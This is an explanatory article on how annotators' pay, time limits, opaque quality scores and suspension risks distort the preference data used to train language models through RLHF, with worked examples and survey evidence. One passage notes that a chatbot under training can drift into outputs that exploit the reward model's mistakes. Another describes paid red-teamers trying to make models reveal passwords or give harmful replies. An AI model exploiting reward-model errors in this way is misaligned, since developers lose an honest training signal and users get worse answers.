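# How Paying People for Value Judgments Distorts the Preference Data Used to Train AI

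## How do paid judgments become the data that trains a model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. This makes them fluent, but it does not settle how they should answer someone who wants help with a lie, or a request that some readers would find harmless and others would not. To settle such questions, developers show people two or more outputs, ask which is better, and train the model to produce outputs like the ones people chose. The recorded judgments are called preference data, and the people who make the judgments, usually for money, are called annotators.

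The best-known way to use preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the human judgments, and then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. According to Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that this approach could train a system without a hand-written reward, and it became the predominant method for aligning language models. People can recognise a good answer even though nobody can write down a formula for one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a core intuition behind the method, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

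Annotation is also a job, in which someone sets the rate, decides which work to reject and chooses whom to invite back. For many of the questions, that person has no correct answer to check the work against. So the data may record either what annotators think or what the terms of payment led them to click.

### One comparison, from the screen to the trained model

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he does not want to visit his mother at Christmas and asks for a convincing story about an emergency at work. The model generates two replies. In reply A, it declines to invent the emergency and offers a kind, honest message instead. In reply B, it supplies the story, with enough detail to answer questions his mother might ask. An annotator reads both and has to choose the better one.

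The interface determines what annotators can say. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, described by Lambert, the annotator talked with the model, picked between two answers and could add notes. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points and no tie, so a person who found the replies equally good still had to favor one. Developers then usually keep only which reply the annotator preferred. The record for the Christmas request contains the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply, but not how strongly the annotator felt or why. Meta did use the strength of preference to train Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank at scale. Even the chosen reply may be bad, because the record shows only that the annotator thought it was better than the other one.

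The reward model turns a pile of such records into scores. It is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number for a prompt and a reply. To connect the numbers to the choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $A$ and $B$ are the two replies. The expression $A \succ B$ means the person judging prefers A to B, and $P$ is the probability of that. The reward model gives reply A the score $r(x,A)$, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of the course that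 accompanies the textbook, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every reply's score would not change any prediction. Lambert also calls the formula a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. It worked in early RLHF and has remained in use.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become probable under the formula. For each record the model incurs a penalty,

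$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen reply leads by a point and rises to 1.31 when it trails by a point. If many people judge the same pair, no single gap can satisfy them all, and the total penalty is lowest where the predicted probability equals the share of people who chose A. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) puts it the same way: training moves the model's win probabilities until they line up with the human win rates in the data. The gap that does this is the log-odds of the recorded share $p$, that is, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. In real datasets few people may see any one pair, and the reward model has to generalise from similar ones, so the log-odds are better read as the value that training pulls towards.

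In the last step the chatbot writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because otherwise it drifts into odd outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Rawat gives the result that this procedure aims at:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

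The starting model writes reply $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$, the ideally trained model writes it with probability $\pi^*(y \mid x)$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A small $\lambda$ lets small differences in score produce large differences in behaviour. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the chatbot directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, and any distortions in the comparisons still affect the chatbot.

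None of these equations includes a term for the annotator's pay, and outsiders can rarely add one. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no one had released an open model with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Judgments without an answer key

Some annotation tasks have a correct answer, determined by facts or a rule, even if it is hard to produce. Solving an equation is one example. If a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a few lines of code can check the result, so developers can build the preference pair automatically. When people do the labelling, an employer can include gold questions, whose answers it has fixed in advance, and see who gets them wrong.

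A value judgment is a statement of what is better, worse, right, wrong or acceptable, for which no agreed correct answer exists. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. The Christmas request is an example. An employer could declare A correct and use the item as a gold question, but the check would then measure agreement with the employer. An annotator who thinks that adults may tell their mothers whatever they like would fail it by answering honestly.

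Most real comparisons mix the two kinds. One reply can be kinder and also contain an error, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The textbook adds that annotators work under instructions, within a culture and under time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. This makes disagreement hard to interpret. If 30% of annotators mislabel a stop sign, those labels are wrong, but if 30% prefer the cover story, that may be exactly what the developer needed to know.

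Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the usual pipeline assumes the person has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They think this is a reasonable approximation when annotators understand the question the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. Disagreement is then mostly random error, which averaging removes. Many simple comparisons of quality plausibly meet these conditions, but moral comparisons are less likely to, and some answers to them reflect no preference at all.

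Three annotators might choose the cover story for different reasons. One has read both replies and thinks a white lie to a mother does no harm. This is a sincere judgment, a report of the view the person holds after considering the item, whatever the report pays. Another is hurrying and clicks the second reply on every item. This is a low-effort response, an answer given with little or no consideration of the item. The last prefers the honest message but believes that the reviewers who approve the work mark refusals down. This is a strategic response, chosen for its effect on pay (or, in other cases, on the trained model) rather than because the person holds that view. All three choices leave the same record, so the reward model treats them alike.

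### How pay can change the record

Rawat writes that feedback is "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed", and labelers may be inattentive, strategic, ideologically motivated or selected by the platform's contracting process. These possibilities can be grouped into three routes, according to the point at which money enters the process.

Pay affects who takes part, because the same rate attracts people in some countries and age groups but not in others. These groups may also differ in their views on lying to relatives, which can change the data even if everyone answers carefully and honestly. If 70% of one pool prefers the honest message and 55% of another does, switching from the first to the second cuts the score gap from 0.85 to 0.20.

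Pay also affects how hard people think. Someone who earns a fixed sum per item earns more per hour by reading less. But judging the replies to the Christmas request takes some reading, because they are long and the difference between a tactful refusal and a preachy one lies in the wording.

The last way payment can distort the data is by changing what annotators choose to report. An annotator may read both replies and form a clear view, but still submit the answer that seems more likely to pass review. Effort doesn't prevent this, because working out what the reviewer wants also takes thought.

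A single change in the terms of work can affect annotators' answers in several ways at once. Higher pay might attract different people, give them a reason to read more carefully, and make them more anxious to keep the job and so more inclined to guess what the employer wants. Someone who sees only that the answers changed cannot tell which of these happened. Lambert's open questions about preference data include whether paid and volunteer labels differ, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

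### Why the direction of an error matters more than its amount

If 70% of annotators prefer A, the honest message, and all of them report their preference sincerely, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two replies will approach $\ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85$ in A's favour.

If 20% of the annotators, a cross-section of the pool, click at random, half of their clicks land on each reply. The recorded share for A is then $0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.66$, and the gap shrinks to 0.66 (coincidentally the same figure). A still wins, and would win on average even if 90% of the annotators clicked at random. The split would then be only 52 to 48, however, and the developer would need many more judgments to detect A's lead.

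If the same 20% always report B instead, because they have come to believe that B pays, they add nothing to A's total. The recorded share is then $0.8 \times 0.70 = 0.56$, and the gap is 0.24. If 30% always report B, the share falls to 0.49 and the gap turns negative. The reward model then learns to score the cover story higher, even though 70% of the annotators prefer the honest message.

The contrast is starker in the trained model. The last column of the table applies Rawat's expression, with $\lambda = 0.1$, to a starting model that writes each of the two replies half the time.

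| Annotators' behaviour | Recorded share for A | Score gap | How often the trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 70% | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| 20% click at random | 66% | 0.66 | 99.87% |
| 20% always report B | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 30% always report B | 49% | −0.04 | 40% |

The percentages only illustrate the mechanism, since the value of $\lambda$ is arbitrary and a real model can write more than two responses. The mechanism itself is general. Training hard against the scores nearly erases the damage from random clicking, because random clicking leaves the sign of the gap intact. If the sign is reversed, the same training magnifies the error.

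Collecting more data reduces random error but not directed error. If 70% of annotators prefer A, but 30% of all annotators report B for pay whatever they prefer, a sample ten times larger gives a more precise estimate of 49%. A 56% share for A could come from a pool in which 56% sincerely prefer A, or from one in which 70% prefer A and a fifth of the annotators report B to please the reviewer. A developer who knew how many annotators were reporting strategically, and in which direction, could correct the estimate, but the comparisons don't contain that information.

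The more evenly people are divided, the less directed error it takes to reverse the result. If a share $p$ sincerely prefers A, B overtakes it once the fraction of annotators who always report B exceeds $1 - 1/(2p)$. That fraction is 44% for a 90% majority, 29% for a 70% majority, and only 9% for a 55% majority. Closely contested questions are often the ones on which a developer most wants people's views. Directed error can also exaggerate a majority. If 70% sincerely prefer A, but A is the answer that pays and 20% of annotators always report it, A's recorded share rises to 76%, a log-odds gap of 1.15.

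Random and systematic errors are harder to separate in practice than in the arithmetic. A hurried annotator who always clicks the left-hand reply adds random error if the software shuffles the positions, but biases the data toward refusals if those usually appear on the left. Hurried annotators may also favour the longer reply, which would bias the data toward length.

### Human and AI feedback in 2026

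Developers now get some judgments from AI models instead of people. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that one human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Machine-generated answers have largely replaced human-written ones as the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. For preference data, academic work finds that AI feedback performs comparably to human feedback, but later studies get the best results by sending the hard items to people and most of the rest to a model, and the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

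Judgments about harm were among the first to shift from people to AI. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaced human annotations of harmlessness with a written list of principles. The model used these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then to compare pairs of answers. The current version of the document, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models and plays a crucial role in their training. Fortune (2026) reported that the models still use it to critique and revise their responses during training, instead of relying solely on human feedback. Anthropic (2026) states the same aim for the Claude 5.5 models, released in September and October, and lists synthetic data and user feedback among their training data.

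Paid people are still part of the process, however. Anthropic says in the July 2026 technical report on Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for that model also lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes data from vendors and experienced professionals alongside synthetic data from OpenAI's own models. Neither company gives the proportions, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

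Human judgments are also still the standard against which AI judgments are measured. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in an AI labeler as any difference between its choice probabilities and those of human evaluators. Lambert reports a similar rule of thumb from early debates, that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. For the Christmas request, that rule holds only if the human errors are mostly random. If pay pushes annotators towards one reply, the human data are biased too, and a developer who uses them to correct an AI labeler passes that bias on to it.

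## What do annotators' pay and working terms reward in practice?

AI developers mostly buy human judgments from other companies, which recruit the annotators, set their pay and decide whose work to accept. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among these companies (Outlier belongs to Scale AI, and DataAnnotation to Surge AI). Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers and names Meta, OpenAI and Google as clients.

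Lambert describes such a purchase from the buyer's side. The developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers the judgments in weekly batches. A small contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks. Developers expect to throw out more of the early batches and hope the later ones will improve the model most. The vendor has to turn the developer's budget, deadline and instructions into terms of work, and annotators respond to those terms.

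### What the work pays

The lowest-paying platforms pay by the task. AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan woman in Medellín who works from home for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents per task. AFP also reported that Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates, but that can hardly be true of a task that pays one cent for several hours of work.

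People with degrees or professional experience can earn far more. AFP found Outlier offering experts $30 to $50 an hour, and a journalist told Nieman Lab in early 2025 that she was making about $35 an hour there, working close to full-time. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors get hundreds of dollars an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

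The most detailed pay figures come from a job board and cover advertised rates, not earnings. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares roles open to US residents on December 4, 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In red-teaming and AI safety, the category closest to paid judgments about harm, the median was $90 overall, $50 at Mercor and $150 at AfterQuery. Some of these medians may be based on only a few adverts, and an advert does not show whether anyone got the job or how many hours it lasted. PYMNTS confirms only that companies advertise rates at the top of the range.

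### From rating replies to writing the criteria

Highly paid professionals often write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer must meet, instead of choosing between two replies. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge, reported that training on people's ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because software can check whether code runs. AI companies therefore began paying professionals in other fields to write rubrics that answers could be checked against. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the job to designing the bar exam.

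A rubric for the Christmas request has to contain a value judgment, unlike one for a tax calculation, which can rely on facts. The writer might give two points for declining to invent the emergency and one for a warm tone. Everyone who later applies the rubric repeats that judgment, whether or not they share it. A careless or strategic line in a rubric can affect the score of every reply graded with it, while a similar choice between two replies spoils only one record.

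Pay can also affect how strict the criteria are. Dzieza found that AI companies sometimes want rubrics only for requests that their model still fails, so workers have to find a "stumper" before they can submit anything. In chemistry that takes a hard question, but on a question of tone or morals, a worker could also make the model fail by setting an unusually strict standard. A worker who has spent hours without finding a stumper has a reason to do this. I infer this from the working terms, as none of Dzieza's interviewees described doing it.

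### What US annotators report

The most detailed evidence on ordinary working terms comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize, and their jobs ranged from rating search results to evaluating chatbots. They reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median week of 29 paid hours.

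People with a grievance or a friend in the union were more likely to see and answer this survey, and the organisations behind it campaign for better conditions, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for all US annotators. Some are also inconsistent, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 23% in one place and 19% in another. The survey is better evidence that certain rules exist, since workers at different vendors described similar ones. It cannot show how much those rules changed anyone's ratings, because AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not compare ratings made under different terms.

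### Time limits

Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker said that if the estimate for checking a video is five minutes and the worker spends ten, Telus pays for five.

Limiting the paid time per item turns an hourly wage into something close to a piece rate, a fixed payment for each completed item. With a five-minute limit and a wage of $15 an hour, an annotator who spends ten minutes on an item earns $1.25, or $7.50 an hour. Long or difficult items need the extra time, so the rule gives annotators the strongest incentive to rush the items where careful responses would be most valuable.

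A former Outlier worker described projects on which a task expired after an hour and paid nothing if the worker had not finished. A worker who is still undecided after 55 minutes can submit any answer and be paid for the hour, or take longer than the deadline allows and be paid nothing.

The same worker had done adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Outlier allowed two hours per task and paid nothing to people who failed to break the model in that time. Success leaves little room for interpretation when the goal is to make the model reveal a password, but when the goal is a harmful reply, testers have to decide what counts as harmful, and they earn money only if they judge that the reply is. This can create directed error by giving testers a reason to label borderline replies harmful. Whether this happened depends on how closely reviewers checked the claimed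 failures.

More than 60% of surveyed annotators skip or escalate tasks at least occasionally because the time allowed is too short, and 33% do so frequently every week. Skipping is more honest than guessing, but it leaves the longest items to annotators who read fast or don't read to the end.

### Unpaid waiting, tests and instructions

Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight hours unpaid earns $11.76 an hour. Qualification tests were unpaid for 53% of respondents, and training was unpaid for 26%.

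Annotators who have already waited unpaid for work have good reason to take whatever arrives. Dzieza describes a Mercor project on which managers announced new tasks in a chat channel and workers dropped what they were doing to claim them before they ran out. This rewards workers for claiming tasks quickly and for finishing them quickly, so that they can claim more. An annotator who skips a task because the topic makes them uneasy, or because they know nothing about it, loses money. Only 13% of the survey's respondents said that they never had to do tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

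Unpaid training also discourages people from reading the instructions, though the effect on their value judgments is unclear. An annotator who has skimmed the client's guidelines may judge the two replies by their own views, which could be sincere, or may copy whatever seemed to be accepted last time.

Terms can also change during a project. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed from Mercor said that demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. One retail expert's target time dropped from eight hours per task to three and a half, and she turned to chatbots for help. Lambert says developers hope to gain most from the late batches of preference data. If preference data projects follow the same course, those batches come from people with the least time and the lowest pay. A developer comparing early and late batches might then mistake a change in terms for a change in what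 people prefer.

### Scores that annotators cannot see

Vendors rate their annotators but often do not explain how. Only 14% of the survey's respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Several said reviewers rejected work without giving a reason. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* similarly reports, from interviews with 137 European data workers, that algorithms decide who gets a task and sometimes what it pays, and that how these algorithms work is often unclear.

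Keeping checks and the reasons for suspensions secret makes more sense for factual labels than for value judgments. Platforms say that explaining suspensions would help scammers, and workers who don't know which items are checks have to take care over all of them. A worker labeling stop signs can find the right answer by looking harder. But to pass a check on whether a reply is too preachy, the worker has to figure out what the reviewer would say.

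A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described a target of 97% accuracy, based on documents that did not cover the range of AI replies they had to rate. Suppose a vendor applied that target to moral comparisons on which people split 70 to 30, and the reviewers always sided with the majority. Sincere annotators would agree with the reviewers on these comparisons 70% of the time on average. Even if they made no mistakes on other items, their average would fall below 97% once more than a tenth of the items were this contested. Some of them could then reach the target only by reporting views they don't hold.

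A former Outlier worker said the projects there "were subjective but they like to say it is objective". The worker, an expert in business, had been marked down by someone who was not. Managers suggested making up for the lost score with more good work, because an appeal took too much labour. An annotator who receives that advice learns that anticipating the reviewer takes less work than arguing.

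### Rating to the client's guidelines

Developers sometimes say what they want. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes internal OpenAI documents about a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each prompt, a contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several replies. One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like.

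A contractor can follow such a guide honestly by judging how well each reply fits it, but this is different from judging which reply is better. OpenAI has good reasons to want less flattery, even if many people enjoy it. But an annotator who likes a gushing answer and marks it down as instructed has recorded OpenAI's preference instead of their own. A developer who then describes the data as what people prefer is describing it incorrectly.

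Guides also leave gaps. The phrase "appropriately warm" does not settle how warm a chatbot should be with a man who is avoiding his mother. The job adverts in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* call for "natural flow" and decisions about tone and audience, which are equally open to interpretation. Annotators can fill these gaps with their own taste or guess at the client's, and the penalty for guessing wrong affects which they choose. Cox's documents show what OpenAI asked contractors to reward, but not how often the contractors disagreed.

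### Monitoring software

Mercor tracked some of its workers to the second with a program called Insightful, according to Dzieza. Mercor could deduct time the program marked as unproductive, and after a few minutes without typing, the program prompted workers to say whether they had been working. A former television producer began switching the program off while he read instructions, so that the reading would not count against his target time.

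In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed complaints about Outlier. According to Bot Mutiny, they allege that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. As of early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*).

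The legal dispute is about privacy, but what the monitoring software can detect matters more for the quality of judgments. Companies say they need it to count hours and catch people who use AI to do the work, and it would probably also catch someone who clicks through fifty comparisons in a minute. It cannot distinguish a person weighing up two replies from one who has left the desk, because both have stopped typing. A worker who fears a pay deduction can keep the mouse moving or decide sooner, and deciding sooner also helps with the time limit.

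### Losing access to work

The strongest incentive may be the chance to keep working. In the union survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost three months of work before a manager intervened and got them back in. Dzieza reports that people on Surge's DataAnnotation platform may log in to find no tasks, with no notice that they have lost the job. At Mercor, some workers who admitted to exceeding a target time were gone by the next day. Mercor's spokesperson replied that this is project-based contract work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

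A simple calculation shows how this could affect a single answer. Take an annotator who prefers reply B but thinks that the reviewer is more likely to approve A. Reporting A is worth more to that person when

$$(q_A - q_B)(w + sL) > c.$$

$q_A$ and $q_B$ are the annotator's estimates of the chances that A and B will pass review. The annotator earns $w$ if the item passes. A rejection adds $s$ to the chance of suspension, and a suspension costs the annotator $L$ in lost earnings. Finally, $c$ is how much the annotator minds reporting a view they do not hold.

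Using the survey's median figures, a five-minute item pays $1.25, and a 13-week suspension costs the worker $5,655 if they find no other work. If one rejection raises the risk of suspension by one in a thousand, and A is 20 percentage points more likely to pass, reporting A gains the annotator about $1.38, which is more than the item pays. Without the threat of suspension, the gain would be 25 cents. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and annotators can't know the true one. But because vendors rarely explain their decisions, a nervous worker might well assume a higher number.

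The same threat can discourage people from telling the client that a guideline is bad. AFP reported that almost 250 people lost their jobs in September 2025 at GlobalLogic, which helps train Google's Gemini, after several had complained about pay. The timing does not prove that the complaints were the reason, but a colleague with doubts about a moral guideline could reasonably take the job losses as a warning.

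### How academic projects recruit and pay

Researchers who study people's values hire from part of the same labour market, but on different terms. For the PRISM dataset (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. The participants described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held live conversations with language models, including some about values and controversial subjects, and scored the replies. PluriHarms, a 2026 benchmark of judgments about harm, contains 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts by 100 people. It includes many prompts chosen because people disagree about them, and records the raters' demographic and psychological traits to help explain the disagreement.

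Both projects asked for people's own views and treated disagreement as a result worth keeping. Prolific pays participants for completing a study, so PRISM participants earned the same whether they preferred blunt or gentle replies. The participants also risked less by being frank, since a study ends after a session or two and few people depend on one research team for their income.

Some of the commercial incentives remain in the academic projects, however. Paying people for each completed study still rewards finishing quickly, and researchers on Prolific can reject work that looks careless. Respondents to the US union survey also named Prolific as an employer, so some people may do both commercial and academic work and bring habits from one to the other. A difference between PRISM and a company's preference data would not show the effect of pay and working terms, because the academic projects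 also recruited different people and asked them different questions.

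## Does the reward on offer change whose values are recorded?

Academic and commercial projects attract different annotators partly because they offer different rewards. Annotation is voluntary, so the judgments come only from people who thought the task worth doing, an effect statisticians call self-selection.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 members, all of whom answer sincerely, and a developer wants to know how many prefer the honest message in the Christmas request. Half the members are strict about lying, and 80% of them prefer the honest message. The other half are lenient, and 30% of them prefer it. When the pay is low, 200 strict members and 100 lenient ones take the task. Raising the pay brings in 250 more lenient members but no more strict ones.

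| Who answers | Strict | Lenient | Recorded share for the honest message | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Those who accept low pay | 200 | 100 | 63% | 0.55 |
| Those who accept high pay | 200 | 350 | 48% | −0.07 |

The higher rate nearly doubles participation and reverses the recorded majority, though no one has changed their mind. The new estimate is almost as far from the true figure as the old one, but in the opposite direction. The average can shift this way only if the groups differ in both their views and their response to the change in pay. If the higher rate had doubled turnout among both strict and lenient members, the recorded share would have stayed at 63%.

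Strict members may take part for less money because they care more about the subject. Groves, Singer and Corning (2000), in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*, argue that the same feature of a survey request matters more to some people than to others. They found that an incentive had less effect on people whose community involvement was already a likely reason to take part. Someone who cares how chatbots treat lying may answer for nothing, while someone with no interest in the subject needs another reason. If so, unpaid judgments aren't a neutral baseline for paid ones, because they over-represent people who care about the subject.

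### Cash, a lottery ticket or a donation

*You Get Who You Pay for* (Hsieh and Kocielnik, 2016) provides the most direct evidence that different rewards attract people with different values. Hsieh and Kocielnik ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers first completed a $1 survey that measured their values on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale. The study focused mainly on openness to change, which covers independence and new experience, and self-transcendence, which is concern for the welfare of others. Scores are relative to a person's own average across all the questions, so they can be negative.

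In the first experiment, 165 people completed an optional second task for a reward they could choose. Of the 83 offered either 25 cents or a one-in-100 chance of $25, 30 took the lottery. They averaged 0.35 on openness to change, against −0.05 for those who took the cash. The other 82 could keep 25 cents or give it to a charity, and 27 gave it away. The donors averaged 1.06 on self-transcendence, against 0.44 for those who kept the money. Each extra point of self-transcendence roughly tripled the odds of donating. An extra point of openness more than doubled the odds of choosing the lottery, but attitude to risk was a better predictor when Hsieh and Kocielnik included it in the analysis.

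All these people had already agreed to take part, so their choices show which reward they preferred, not whether the reward persuaded them to take part. Hsieh and Kocielnik tested that in the second experiment by randomly offering each of 817 people nothing, cash, a lottery ticket or a donation, with a smaller and a larger version of each reward. A little under half completed the task. The table shows how much one extra point on each value multiplied the odds of completing it (1 would mean no effect).

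| Reward on offer | Openness to change | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| Cash | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Lottery | 1.40 | 1.12 |
| Donation | 1.04 | 1.68 |

Donations drew people who value others' welfare, as in the first experiment. Hsieh and Kocielnik also count the lottery result as a replication, but it is much weaker. Openness predicted participation almost as well when the reward was cash (1.32) as when it was a lottery (1.40), and better when there was no reward. They fitted a separate model for each reward and did not test whether the effects differed, so the gap between lottery and cash could easily be chance.

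They attribute the figure of 1.58 to the task, brainstorming unusual uses for a brick (a coin in the first experiment), which people who value independence may enjoy enough to do for free. The results show that a reward can change the mix of values among participants, but nobody in either experiment made a moral judgment, so I am inferring that this would change ratings of harm or honesty too. Paying in donations would be a poor way to fill a dataset, since fewer people took part for a donation than for nothing.

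In two experiments with students, mentioning money attracted more participants but did not change their mix of preferences. Abeler and Nosenzo (2014), in *Self-selection into laboratory experiments*, varied the email that invited first-year students to join a pool of research participants. Sign-ups fell by two-thirds when the email did not mention money, but the students who joined were no more or less generous in later tests. Schulz, Sunde and colleagues (2019), in *Selection into Experiments*, had already measured the preferences of 1,722 Swiss students in class, so they could also compare participants with the students who stayed away. Mentioning money raised participation by about half without changing the mix of preferences among participants. With either email, however, the students who took part were more selfish on average than those who did not.

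These experiments varied what the invitation mentioned, while Hsieh and Kocielnik varied the reward itself, which may explain the different results. Schulz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a larger guaranteed fee attracted more risk-averse students. I think the kind of reward can matter, but advertising the pay probably does little to change whose values a project records.

### Higher pay in a Norwegian survey

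Developers are more likely to change the amount they pay than to switch from cash to donations. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) found that higher pay attracted a less representative group to a survey about work during Norway's first COVID-19 lockdown. One might expect the reverse, because fewer people refuse a better-paid task.

Statistics Norway invited 10,000 randomly chosen adults, most of them online. Each online invitation came with a randomly assigned chance, between zero and 10%, of winning a 1,000-kroner card (about $110). The agency had earnings and employment records for everyone it invited, so the researchers could compare the people who answered with the whole population.

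Participation rose from 45.7% with no incentive to 51.6% with a 7% or 10% chance of winning $110. But the gap between respondents' earnings and the population average also grew. Before the lockdown, respondents who were offered no incentive had earned 18% more than the average, and those in the high-incentive group had earned 30% more. The researchers estimate that people who answered only because of the higher incentive had earned about $6,800 a month, against $3,700 for those who would have answered anyway. The $6,800 figure is imprecise, with a standard error of $1,740.

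When people said whether they had applied for unemployment benefits, 98% of their answers matched official records, and accuracy hardly varied with the incentive. But 7.5% of respondents in the group with no incentive reported an application, compared with 10.4% in the high-incentive group. The share rose because different people responded, as in the Christmas example.

The survey measured jobs and earnings in one unusual spring, so a developer cannot use it to predict which moral views higher pay would attract. It does show that a higher response rate does not guarantee a more representative sample. Reminder emails also changed the mix of respondents, but in the opposite direction to the incentives, apparently because the reminders reached people who had never noticed the invitation. A vendor that raises its rates and sends more invitations in the same week could find it very hard to tell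 why its annotators' views had shifted.

### When demographic weighting fails

The standard remedy for an unrepresentative sample is demographic weighting. If young people make up half the population but a third of the sample, each young person's answer is counted more heavily so that together their answers carry half the total weight. The method assumes that within each demographic group, the people who answered hold the same views on average as those who didn't.

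Weighting works perfectly if everyone over 40 in the Christmas example is strict and everyone younger is lenient. At the high rate of pay, each of the 200 older annotators gets a weight of 2.5 and each of the 350 younger ones a weight of 1.43. The weighted share for the honest message is then 55%, the true figure.

Now suppose strictness is unrelated to age, so half of each age group is strict. Pay attracts lenient people of all ages equally, so the sample, like the population, has as many older people as younger ones. Weighting by age therefore changes nothing, and the recorded share stays at 48%. A developer who checked only the demographics would think the sample was representative.

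Weighting can make the estimate worse. Suppose the task attracts 300 of the 500 older members, 150 strict and 150 lenient, but only 150 of the younger ones, 25 strict and 125 lenient. The unweighted share for the honest message is 49%. Weighting counts each younger annotator twice as much as each older one. Because the younger members who took the task are unusually lenient, the share falls to 47%, further from the true 55%.

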